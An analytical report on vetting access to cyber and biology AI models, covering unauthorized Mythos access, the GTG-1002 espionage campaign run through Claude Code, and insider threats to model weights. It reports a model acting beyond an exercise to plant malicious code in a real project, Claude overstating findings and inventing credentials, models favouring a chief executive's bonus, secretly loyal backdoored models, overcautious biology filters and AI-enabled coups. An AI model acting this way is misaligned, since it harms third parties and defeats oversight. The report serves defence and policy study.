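Anthropic started with a much smaller group. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, and it promised up to $100 million in free use.

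In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), these included power, water and healthcare companies. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access. Outsiders also used Mythos Preview without permission, even though members were chosen carefully.

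On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described it as the same underlying model "with the safeguards lifted in some areas". Anthropic therefore did not need to train a weaker model for the public, as long as the classifiers worked. A US government order in June temporarily interrupted access to Mythos 5.

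Anthropic later looked for ways to help people it had not vetted for direct access. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer a model themselves. Anthropic's product Claude Security runs Mythos on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos into their products on similar terms.

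This approach relies less on the recipient's honesty, but someone who scanned stolen code could still use the list of flaws. They would have to turn the flaws into attacks without Mythos, which takes skill or another model.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic expanded its verification programme to give more users direct access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers. One of them, Defense Access, is for security teams and individual researchers, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. An individual must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also state that they require more than a password to log in and replace their access keys at least every seven days.

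Red Team Access is only for organisations that test security by attacking it, and each can have up to 75 approved users. A testing firm needs public proof of its competence, such as accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a client reference or a recent piece of work. Anthropic also requires background checks on staff. It aims to decide on applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

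Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, and allows up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Anthropic is moving Glasswing's existing members into this tier.

Anthropic's rules control how a company manages access more closely than OpenAI's do. In the two higher tiers, a company can add only people from the team it named in its application, and if it exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it complies. But Anthropic mostly accepts the company's word that it has done the background checks and secured its devices. Anthropic can enforce the user limit more reliably because its software can count users.

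Like OpenAI, Anthropic forbids approved companies from using their access to serve clients without separate permission. A security firm can get that permission if only its own staff use Claude and clients receive only the finished work. Anthropic also bans some uses in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

Biology has a separate programme. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explains that Fable blocks professional biology and drug-development questions, so most researchers in these fields have to use the less capable Opus models. Anthropic set up its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government to give some of them access to Mythos. The consultancy IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the programme as invitation-only in September. Researchers could apply by November, when Mythos 5.2 was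 released, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a specialised biology model, to approved business customers in the United States. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* lists three conditions. An organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users in secure environments. In September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

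Bruce Ivins's laboratory would easily have met the first condition and might have met the other two on paper. Biology is also harder to vet than security because a security tester can show that a system's owner has agreed to an attack, but no one can give comparable permission for work on a pathogen that might spread to other people.

### Keeping customers' records private

Developers host these models, so they can in principle watch every request, but many business customers do not want them to. Banks and law firms handle confidential information, and some had contracts that required an AI developer to delete their requests and the model's answers immediately. The industry calls this zero data retention.

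Deleting data immediately makes some misuse very hard to detect. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through. Most of them may not look alarming to a program that checks each request separately, but comparing them would make the pattern obvious. People running espionage campaigns can also divide their work into harmless-looking tasks, and the use of a stolen login may stand out only when compared with the owner's normal habits.

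From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required business customers of Fable and Mythos to let it keep their records for 30 days. Its staff cannot read them by default, but a small group of reviewers can look at a conversation if, for example, an automated system flags it. A tamper-proof log records each review.

Many regulated companies still found this hard to accept, and Anthropic designed an alternative with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the customer will keep the records in its own cloud storage, Anthropic's software will search them for signs of serious misuse, and any warning will go to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers will have to provide the staff to review these warnings.

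This should work well against someone who has stolen an employee's login, because the company wants to catch him. It is much weaker if the culprit is the person who receives the warnings, as Peter Williams might have been at Trenchant. Anthropic's software would at least search the records continuously, whereas NSO sees its customers' logs only during an investigation.

OpenAI chose a different compromise, Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined warning, while preserving the customer's zero-retention terms. OpenAI was testing it with a few customers in August, and now generally requires it for zero-retention customers whose software uses GPT-6 Cyber. Because the warning goes outside the customer's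 company, a manager involved in the misuse would find it harder to suppress. Its value depends on how much OpenAI can learn from it, since a warning without details may not justify cutting off a large customer.

Anthropic's alternative was not yet generally available when the company released Mythos 5.2 in November. Until it is, eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had zero data retention can keep it. By Anthropic's own reasoning, this is a significant gap, because some approved customers can use its strongest security model with reduced safeguards and leave no stored records to search for patterns. The exception depends on the assumption that these companies are unusually trustworthy, which they may be.

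### Who gets to defend themselves

Selective access gives AI companies a lot of power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says that a security company's advantage used to come largely from its staff, data and infrastructure, but now also depends on which models it can use. Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it sells Claude Security and decides whether rival products may use Mythos.

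Both companies can reply that they now publish criteria and accept applications from individuals, and that access without any selection would give attackers the same tools. Anthropic also suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over such large security projects. The US government's involvement in the highest tier makes the choice less purely commercial, but that may not reassure a foreign power company. Published criteria also give limited help to rejected applicants who can't find out which check they failed.

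Access alone may not help the organisations that most need protection. Members of the team behind *Asymmetry by Design* complained in Lawfare, an online national security publication, that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a concrete strategy for turning access into better defence for these organisations. A small hospital could receive a list of 200 flaws and have nobody to fix them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* also says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws has become the bottleneck.

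Expert agencies have done better. OpenAI reports that ENISA used its models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and that CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity team, used them to help find six in MikroTik router software. The makers fixed all ten. In a wider European review with several companies' models, software maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. However, OpenAI chose which successes to describe, and the agencies already employed people who could check the models' findings.

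Anthropic has committed $35 million in AI model credits for securing open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The credits help some people who could not otherwise afford this work, although they don't cover a programmer's time.

### Honest people who are refused

Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and a talented tester without certificates or a registered firm may struggle to qualify above the lowest tier. Most of the people these rules keep out are probably honest, as with other screens for rare wrongdoers.

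The public models also block honest requests. Anthropic admitted when it released Fable 5 that its safeguards were stricter than ideal. It adjusted them in August, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology questions passed to a less capable model by about 85% in its tests. Many of these were everyday questions about things like symptoms and laboratory results. The original safeguards therefore caught many questions that Anthropic later decided it could safely answer, but the 85% figure does not measure how many dangerous questions the looser version now misses.

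The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly for most users. On one test of scientific tasks, the public version of the 5.2 model scored 74.6% and the version for vetted users scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervened. But the average doesn't show how much the effect varies by field. A drug researcher loses the best model for much of her work, while a physicist may never notice the safeguards.

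Both companies soften their refusals. Someone waiting for one of Anthropic's higher tiers can use a lower one if they qualify for it, and rejected applicants can try again after seven days. Letting people reapply is fair to those who made a mistake on the form, but it also gives impostors more chances to learn which evidence works.

### Misuse inside an approved organisation

Williams would probably have passed every check in these programmes. The checks establish that an organisation does real security work, and Trenchant did.

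Developers argue that admission is only the first control. They can monitor use, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. This is an advantage over an export licence like CyberPoint's. But a dishonest tester's requests would look much like his ordinary work. If his job is to write exploits, one more will not stand out, and the harm occurs when he sells it, which the developer cannot see.

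Even if such cases are rare, there could be many in total. Suppose each approved user has a 0.1% chance of misusing the model in any year, the same invented rate as in the earlier calculation. A company with 75 users would then have about a 7% chance of at least one case a year, and 200 such companies would average 15 cases a year in total.

The true rate of misuse is unknown. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published how many applicants they have refused, how many approvals they have withdrawn or how many approved users they have caught misusing a model. NSO, by contrast, reported for some years how many customers it had dropped. It would also be useful to know how long each case of AI misuse lasted and who noticed it. If customers or victims reported most of the cases, the monitoring would be weaker than it sounds.

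### Models that need no permission

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, without applying for access. If such models are only a few months behind the best ones, an attacker can wait for them to catch up instead of trying to deceive OpenAI or Anthropic.

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that these capabilities will spread. When OpenAI launched its pilot, it said that many models with security skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. Anthropic has described Glasswing as giving defenders "a window of time" to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar models. On this view, trusted access is worth having even if it works for only a few months, because attackers who get such models later will find fewer flaws.

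The head start helps more when people install fixes quickly. A company that updates its computers within days could be much safer by the time a comparable open-weight model appears. Many others will still be running vulnerable software, like the owners of the outdated iPhones targeted in the Coruna attacks. A published fix can also help attackers, since comparing the old and new code often reveals the flaw.

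A head start helps defenders less in biology than in software security, because vaccines and treatments usually take far longer to develop than software fixes. Vetting users of biology models therefore has to keep the capability away from attackers for years rather than months, and it would achieve little once an open-weight model offered the same help. The main remaining obstacles for attackers would then be the need for materials and hands-on skill.

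## Access by outsiders and impostors: Mythos Preview and the GTG-1002 campaign

Vetting the users of an AI model only works if nobody else can use it and the vetted users told the truth. Anthropic had trouble keeping other people out on the day it launched Project Glasswing, its programme for selected partners. Some months earlier, some of its users had been spies posing as security testers.

### The Discord group

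On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private Discord channel had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. The group said it had started on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model and restricted it to chosen organisations. It used the access of one member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic.

Most of this rests on the group's own account. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) identifies Bloomberg's source as the contractor and says Bloomberg received screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model in April, but it doesn't establish when they first got access. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* attributes the date of 7 April to the group.

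Anthropic confirmed to Bloomberg only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning an outside supplier's systems. It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that supplier or affected Anthropic's own systems. It neither confirmed nor denied that the group had used Mythos Preview.

The group said it had used the model for harmless jobs such as building simple websites. According to ETV Bharat, it avoided security work because that might have drawn attention. This is plausible, since the channel existed to find out about unreleased AI models and its members may just have been curious, but people who had used Mythos Preview to break into a bank would be unlikely to tell a journalist. The group also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models, a claim that The Decoder's *Unauthorized users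 breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* attributes only to Bloomberg's source.

If the group's dates are right, the unauthorised use lasted at least two weeks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic's statement reads as if the company had just learned of the intrusion from someone else, though it may have spotted the intruders earlier and left the access open to watch them. The case became public because the intruders talked to a reporter, which a foreign intelligence service would not have done.

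Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that was a case of illicit distillation, or training another model on the first one's answers. The Discord group isn't among the cases, but Anthropic picked cases that were notable or new, so the omission is only weak evidence that the group did nothing worse than build websites.

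### What the list of partners controlled

Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing carefully, but the contractor's access came through a supplier, so even perfect vetting of Apple and Microsoft would have made no difference. The contractor was an insider, and letting the rest of the group use that access was diversion. The others never applied for access, so they didn't have to lie to get it. It's unclear whether Anthropic had approved the contractor to use Mythos Preview or had given the access for other work.

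The list also left out at least one obvious defender. CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure from hackers, did not have the model at the time, according to an Axios report cited by Tech Brew.

A leak could also have come from the partners. David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies. "It was bound to happen," he said. Rough arithmetic supports him. If 3,000 people had access and each had a 0.1% chance of passing it on in a given year, the invented rate used earlier, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 95%.

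At that rate, though, the chance of a leak on the first day would be less than 1%. One case can't establish the rate, but the date suggests the risk is not spread evenly over the year. Launches attract people who want to try a new model first, and this group was already looking for new models. A developer should probably watch its suppliers' accounts most closely in the first few days, when its own staff are busiest.

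Lindner also concluded that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. That goes too far, because the forum had a member with valid access and Chinese intelligence may not have found such a person. Still, the forum's success shows that a spy might not need to attack Anthropic's main systems or fool any of its partners.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the incident to the practice of restricting access through suppliers' environments instead of technical controls. The two are hard to separate, because a supplier's login is itself a technical control. The weakness is that Anthropic depended on another company to identify the model's users.

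### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign run largely through Claude Code, its programming tool. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it called GTG-1002. The group did not need a contractor because Anthropic sold Claude Code to the public. The operators presented themselves as security testers from legitimate firms.

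The operators targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, so if the attribution is right, they also got round that restriction.

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated it for about ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The company did not explain exactly how it detected the campaign. The pace of the requests may have helped, since the operators' software sent thousands of them, often several per second, faster than any human tester could type.

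Ten days is much shorter than the 40 months between Peter Williams's first sale of stolen exploits and his confession. Anthropic had the advantage of hosting the model, so it could examine the requests and close the accounts itself. But the ten days started when Anthropic became suspicious, and its public account doesn't establish how long the campaign had been running by then. The bans also could not recover any data the operators had already copied.

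### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign. Several security specialists were sceptical. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. The researcher Kevin Beaumont and others complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders check whether the same attackers had entered their systems.

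Anthropic's own report gave some support to the sceptics. The company acknowledged that Claude had often overstated its findings and had sometimes made up login details that did not work. It also had to correct the first version of the report, which had put the pace at thousands of requests per second.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic favours more regulation than LeCun does, and a story about spies who rely on Claude also advertises how capable Claude is. But a company embarrasses itself by announcing that its product helped a foreign state break into other companies, so Anthropic also had a reason not to exaggerate.

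The dispute over whether Claude did 80–90% of the work matters a lot for predicting future attacks, but very little for deciding whether a developer can believe what users say about their purpose. Even if Claude did only a third of the work, it did so for people who had lied about who they were. The attribution to a state matters more here, because a state can create a much better disguise than an ordinary criminal can. Outsiders cannot check that attribution from what Anthropic published.

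### How much a stated purpose is worth

A statement of purpose helps tell honest users from hostile ones only if hostile users find it harder to make. Anyone can claim to be a security tester. Suppose, in an invented example, that one in 100 people asking for help with attacks is hostile. If everyone who asks claims to be a tester, the developer learns nothing from the claim, and one in 100 of the people it believes is still hostile.

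Requiring proof that takes time and money to acquire works better. Suppose the developer asks for certified staff, a year in business and a client reference, and that 90% of honest firms but only 10% of hostile applicants can supply them. The hostile share of those admitted then falls to about one in 890. If the hostile applicants are intelligence services that can set up a convincing front company half the time, it falls only to about one in 180. The requirement would still be worthwhile, but it works worst against the kind of impostor that Anthropic says it faced.

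The owner of a system can confirm whether a security test is genuine, so asking any one of the 30 targets would have exposed the operators of GTG-1002. Some services that scan websites for flaws already ask customers to prove first that they control the site, by placing a code on it. An AI developer could ask for similar proof before letting a model attack a live system.

This would not cover all honest work, because a researcher who studies a widely used program has no single owner to ask. It would also miss an impostor who asks for an exploit without naming a target. It would be most useful when the model itself carries out the attack, as Claude reportedly did for GTG-1002.

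### Which present checks would have helped

OpenAI's and Anthropic's current programmes include several checks that did not apply in either case and would have helped to different degrees.

| Check | Discord group | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity or business check | Little help, since the contractor's access was valid | Might stop a careless impostor, but not a good front company |
| Proof of past testing work | No help | Would add delay and expense |
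| Hardware key for logging in | Would make access harder to share, unless the contractor cooperated | No help |
| List of approved internet addresses | Would block outsiders who connected from elsewhere | Little help, since an impostor could register its own |
| Limit on the number of users | Would help only if each outsider needed an account | Little help |
| Monitoring for misuse | Would probably miss simple websites | Detected the campaign after it had started |

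The checks on customers would have stopped the Discord group only if Anthropic had imposed the same rules on its suppliers. A list of approved addresses looks the most promising, because it would have blocked the group's other members unless they could connect through the supplier's own systems. If access keys had been replaced weekly, as Anthropic now requires of approved organisations, the group would have needed the contractor's continued help.

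Monitoring would have needed to detect unauthorized users as well as harmful requests. A system that searches for attacks would not flag a request for a web page. The monitoring would have had to detect that a supplier's account was building websites unrelated to the supplier's work, or that several people seemed to be using the account at once.

The checks in the trusted-access programmes would have mattered against GTG-1002 only if its operators had needed to apply. They used the public version of Claude, which was already meant to refuse malicious requests. A spy has no reason to submit a photo ID and a client reference if a false explanation still works on the public model. The effectiveness of vetting therefore depends on how firmly the public version refuses, but firmer refusals also block more honest testers who have not applied or cannot qualify.

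If the refusals hold, the operators would have to create a front company, steal an approved firm's login, or get someone hired at an approved firm or at the developer. A large intelligence service could do any of these, but they take more time and leave more evidence than opening an ordinary account. A front company could also lose its access as soon as one victim complained, and its owners would then have to start again.

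### When the user is honest

Even an honest recipient who uses the model only for approved work cannot guarantee that the model will stay within that work, because it may take actions that nobody asked for. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, set several models a hacking exercise. It deliberately gave them internet access and turned off the filters that developers use to block misuse. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm. AISI cautions that its choices partly enabled the behaviour and that it cannot yet say how likely this is elsewhere. The models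 it tested were not commercially available in that configuration. The problem doesn't seem to be limited to one developer, though. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, repeated the exercise in simulation and found similar results in other companies' models, though less prominently. An approved company therefore needs to limit which systems the model can reach and monitor what it does there, however much the developer trusts the company's staff.

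## Staff of AI companies as insiders

Customers can use only the version of a model that the developer offers, but some of the developer's employees and contractors can access the weights, versions without safeguards, models that nobody outside the company has seen, and the training process for the next model.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff can get a new model weeks or months before the public. Anthropic's employees had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it, and OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual refusals, to test what a model could do in the worst case. Anthropic used one to test how much Mythos Preview helps people plan laboratory work with viruses.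 An employee assigned to such a test gets an unrestricted model without needing a front company or a false story.

Few employees have every kind of access. A salesperson may only get to try the model before its release, while an engineer who runs the training computers might be able to change what it learns.

### Three things an insider could do

To steal a model's weights, an insider has to reach the machines that store them, move a very large file out of the company unnoticed, and find enough chips to run the model. The file's size helps the defender. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the company's network let only one gigabyte an hour out to unapproved destinations, the copying would take about 83 days. But once the file is out, the thief can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't switch it off.

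No developer has publicly confirmed that an employee stole the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. The chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed a smaller leak in January 2024, when an employee of a customer with early access to its models put a compressed copy of an older one online.

Using an internal model for private ends is much easier. An employee with a login has to make a request that passes for work, get past any remaining refusals, and use the answer elsewhere. Someone like Peter Williams, who sold his employer's exploits, wouldn't have to take existing files if a model could write new exploits for him. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies measure how much more an internal model helps with weapons than public models do. That extra help shrinks once a comparable model becomes public, so the risk from insiders is greatest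 in the weeks before a release.

An insider could also train a model to have a secret loyalty, which *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines as one that makes a model covertly advance a particular party's interests while appearing to operate normally. The insider would have to alter the training data or code without a colleague noticing, and the loyalty would have to survive later training and tests. Someone would then have to use the model in a situation where the loyalty mattered. The researchers built models with narrow secret loyalties and found that audits limited to a model's answers can miss them.

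Nobody has publicly documented a real case of staff at an AI company sabotaging a model by giving it a secret loyalty. Delaney and colleagues worry that such sabotage could build up over time, because companies use their models to help produce the next ones. A developer that discovered a secret loyalty in a hosted model could at least withdraw the model.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented prosecution of an AI company's employee is that of Linwei Ding, whom Google hired in 2019. He worked on software that helps the chips in Google's data centres run AI models efficiently, and the job gave him legitimate access to confidential designs.

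According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded Google's files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. Less than a month after he started, a young Chinese company called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about his dealings with either company.

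Google monitored some data transfers and logged what employees sent to outside storage. It also restricted network access for staff who travelled to China and limited the most sensitive documents to people whose jobs involved them. None of these measures exposed Ding's uploads at the time, partly because he copied the files in a way that helped him avoid immediate detection.

Google noticed him only when he uploaded more files from China on 2 December 2023. Six days later he told an investigator that he wanted the files as a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all his copies. He didn't mention the earlier uploads, and Google apparently didn't look for them. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

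Three days after that, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It locked his laptop, searched his past activity and found the uploads, 19 months after the first one. Investigators also watched camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was in China.

The first inquiry relied too much on Ding's own word. The evidence was already in Google's records on 8 December, but he kept his access for three more weeks. He downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer in that time, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*.

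In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no trial evidence linking Ding's Chinese colleagues to the state.

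On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the judge thought it too lenient. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, while Ding's lawyers wanted home confinement.

The judge's descriptions of Ding's crime are hard to reconcile. In August he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Perhaps he thought Ding was persistent in taking the files but ineffective in using them.

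The US government is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts, and in October 2026 it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious".

Ding's files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from purchased chips, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. There is no public evidence that he took the weights of a frontier model, which would give a rival the model itself. A rival with only the designs would still have to make or buy the hardware and train a model on it.

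At the trial of a former Google engineer for stealing trade secrets, the defence argued that large numbers of Google's employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales de tecnología* (2026). The jury still found that the documents were trade secrets. Both may have a point, since even a restricted group can be very large at a company of Google's size.

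### Workers hired under false names

Ding was hired under his own name, but thousands of North Korean computer specialists look for remote work under other people's names. The US government says their salaries help pay for North Korea's weapons programmes. Typically, a worker applies with an American's stolen identity, and an accomplice in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it online so that the worker appears to be in the country.

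One accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, was sentenced in July 2025 to more than eight years in prison. According to the Department of Justice, her scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American businesses, including a Silicon Valley technology company, and brought in more than $17 million. In separate cases announced in June 2025, the department said North Korean workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies. One person involved accessed files, including export-controlled technical data, at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI equipment.

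These figures count discovered cases, and some companies may appear in both. They show that ordinary hiring checks failed hundreds of times, but not what share of remote staff are impostors. Most of the workers seem to have wanted wages, but according to a December 2024 indictment, some stole their employers' source code and threatened to publish it unless they were paid.

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using Claude to pass technical interviews and then to do the work. Fraudsters may now need much less skill to keep such jobs than they once did.

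No leading AI developer has publicly said that it hired one of these workers for a job with access to model weights. Meeting new staff in person and giving them their laptops at the office would stop most versions of the scheme. Neither step would catch a spy who applies under his own name and is good at the job.

### What companies say they do

Much current thinking about protecting weights goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the think tank RAND. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing or threatening an employee, and defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker a company should be able to stop.

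| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND recommended storing model weights in fewer places, giving fewer people access to them and setting up a programme against insider threats. It thought that reaching level 5, the highest of its five security levels, would take years and require the government's help. Google DeepMind's safety framework now refers to these levels in setting out how well to protect more dangerous models.

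An insider working for a foreign intelligence service doesn't fit neatly into level 3, because they have an employee's access and a state's resources. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, in which the company says that defending against sophisticated insiders would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This admission is unusually frank, and other developers' silence on the point isn't evidence that they do better.

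| Measure | What a company has said or reporters have found | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which staff could learn about new models | Very little, since developers rarely publish how many people have access |
| Approval by two people | Anthropic said in 2025 that it required this for access to weights | No detailed public test |
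| Logging | Google records employees' file transfers | Evidence in a criminal case |
| Background checks | OpenAI's job advertisements tell applicants to expect them | Little about their depth |

Outside auditors certify that many of these companies follow ordinary security practices. These certificates mainly reassure business customers about their own data and don't establish whether a determined employee could steal the weights. The best evidence about any of the four measures comes from Google's logs, which helped convict Ding, although nobody searched them in time to stop him.

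Requiring a second signature works well for copying weights, because few people have a good reason to copy them. Staff send too many everyday requests to a model for a colleague to approve each one, so the company has to rely on searching its records instead. No developer is known to watch its staff as closely as personnel reliability programmes watch people who work with nuclear weapons.

New laws in California and New York require developers to describe their plans for managing risks from internal use, but Delaney and colleagues note that the laws set no minimum standard for those plans. They propose that companies tell regulators how many people have each kind of access, how many can use models without safeguards, and how many security violations have occurred. Companies would submit these figures confidentially, because publishing details of their defences could help a thief. This would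 be a clear improvement on general assurances if the regulator has staff who can check the figures.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields for *AI Security Priorities*. They say that developers face threats from states "that exceed what any single company can address alone", and they want the government to share classified intelligence and help adapt vetting to jobs in AI. Their ten most important priorities include a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing model weights but not vetting, perhaps because hardware depends less on people's honesty.

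They also recommend auditing AI companies. The paper discloses that several contributors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, so RAND had independent reviewers examine the work. The recommendation still makes sense, because people outside these companies can confirm so little.

### When the leaders are the danger

Background checks, logs and second signatures all depend on someone honest being in charge of them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider the case where the people in charge are the threat. They argue that a few leaders of an AI company, government or army could use sole control of very advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

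*AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the state. These people can refuse, as Egypt's army did in 2011, but in most coups they go along with whoever looks likely to win.

The next premise is that AI will outperform the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking, and so could replace many of the people who might refuse. Current models have not replaced an army. Taking over a country requires physical force, and a data centre needs electricity and maintenance staff. How far the premise holds will depend largely on how much countries automate their armed forces.

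The third premise is that the AI would obey the plotters. Davidson and colleagues think this could happen if leaders openly made an AI workforce loyal to themselves, or if someone gave it a secret loyalty. A small group might also keep the most capable systems for its own use.

Some evidence suggests that models may favour their boss without being trained to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) asked eight frontier models to recommend investments for an invented company, in 5,757 trials. The investments cost money at first and paid off later, and a document told the model that the chief executive's bonus depended on a profit target. The researchers varied how close the company was to the target to test whether the bonus affected the advice, and concluded that the models acted to benefit the chief executive, even at the company's expense. Protecting a bonus is far less serious than helping with a coup,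 but the result suggests that a model inside an organisation may confuse the organisation's interests with those of the person it reports to.

Developers can train models to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's published principles for Claude, for example, prohibit it from helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Such training protects against an ordinary employee who wants to misuse the finished model, but much less against an executive who can order a different version.

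Finally, the plotters can succeed only if nobody else can stop them in time. If several developers have models of similar strength, the others could help a government resist. The argument is therefore much stronger if one project is far ahead.

Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups*, is that plotters who replace people with AI must trust it to hand over the power it wins, and would have few people left to keep it in check. This might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could go ahead and make an AI takeover more likely, so the attempt would be no less dangerous for everyone else.

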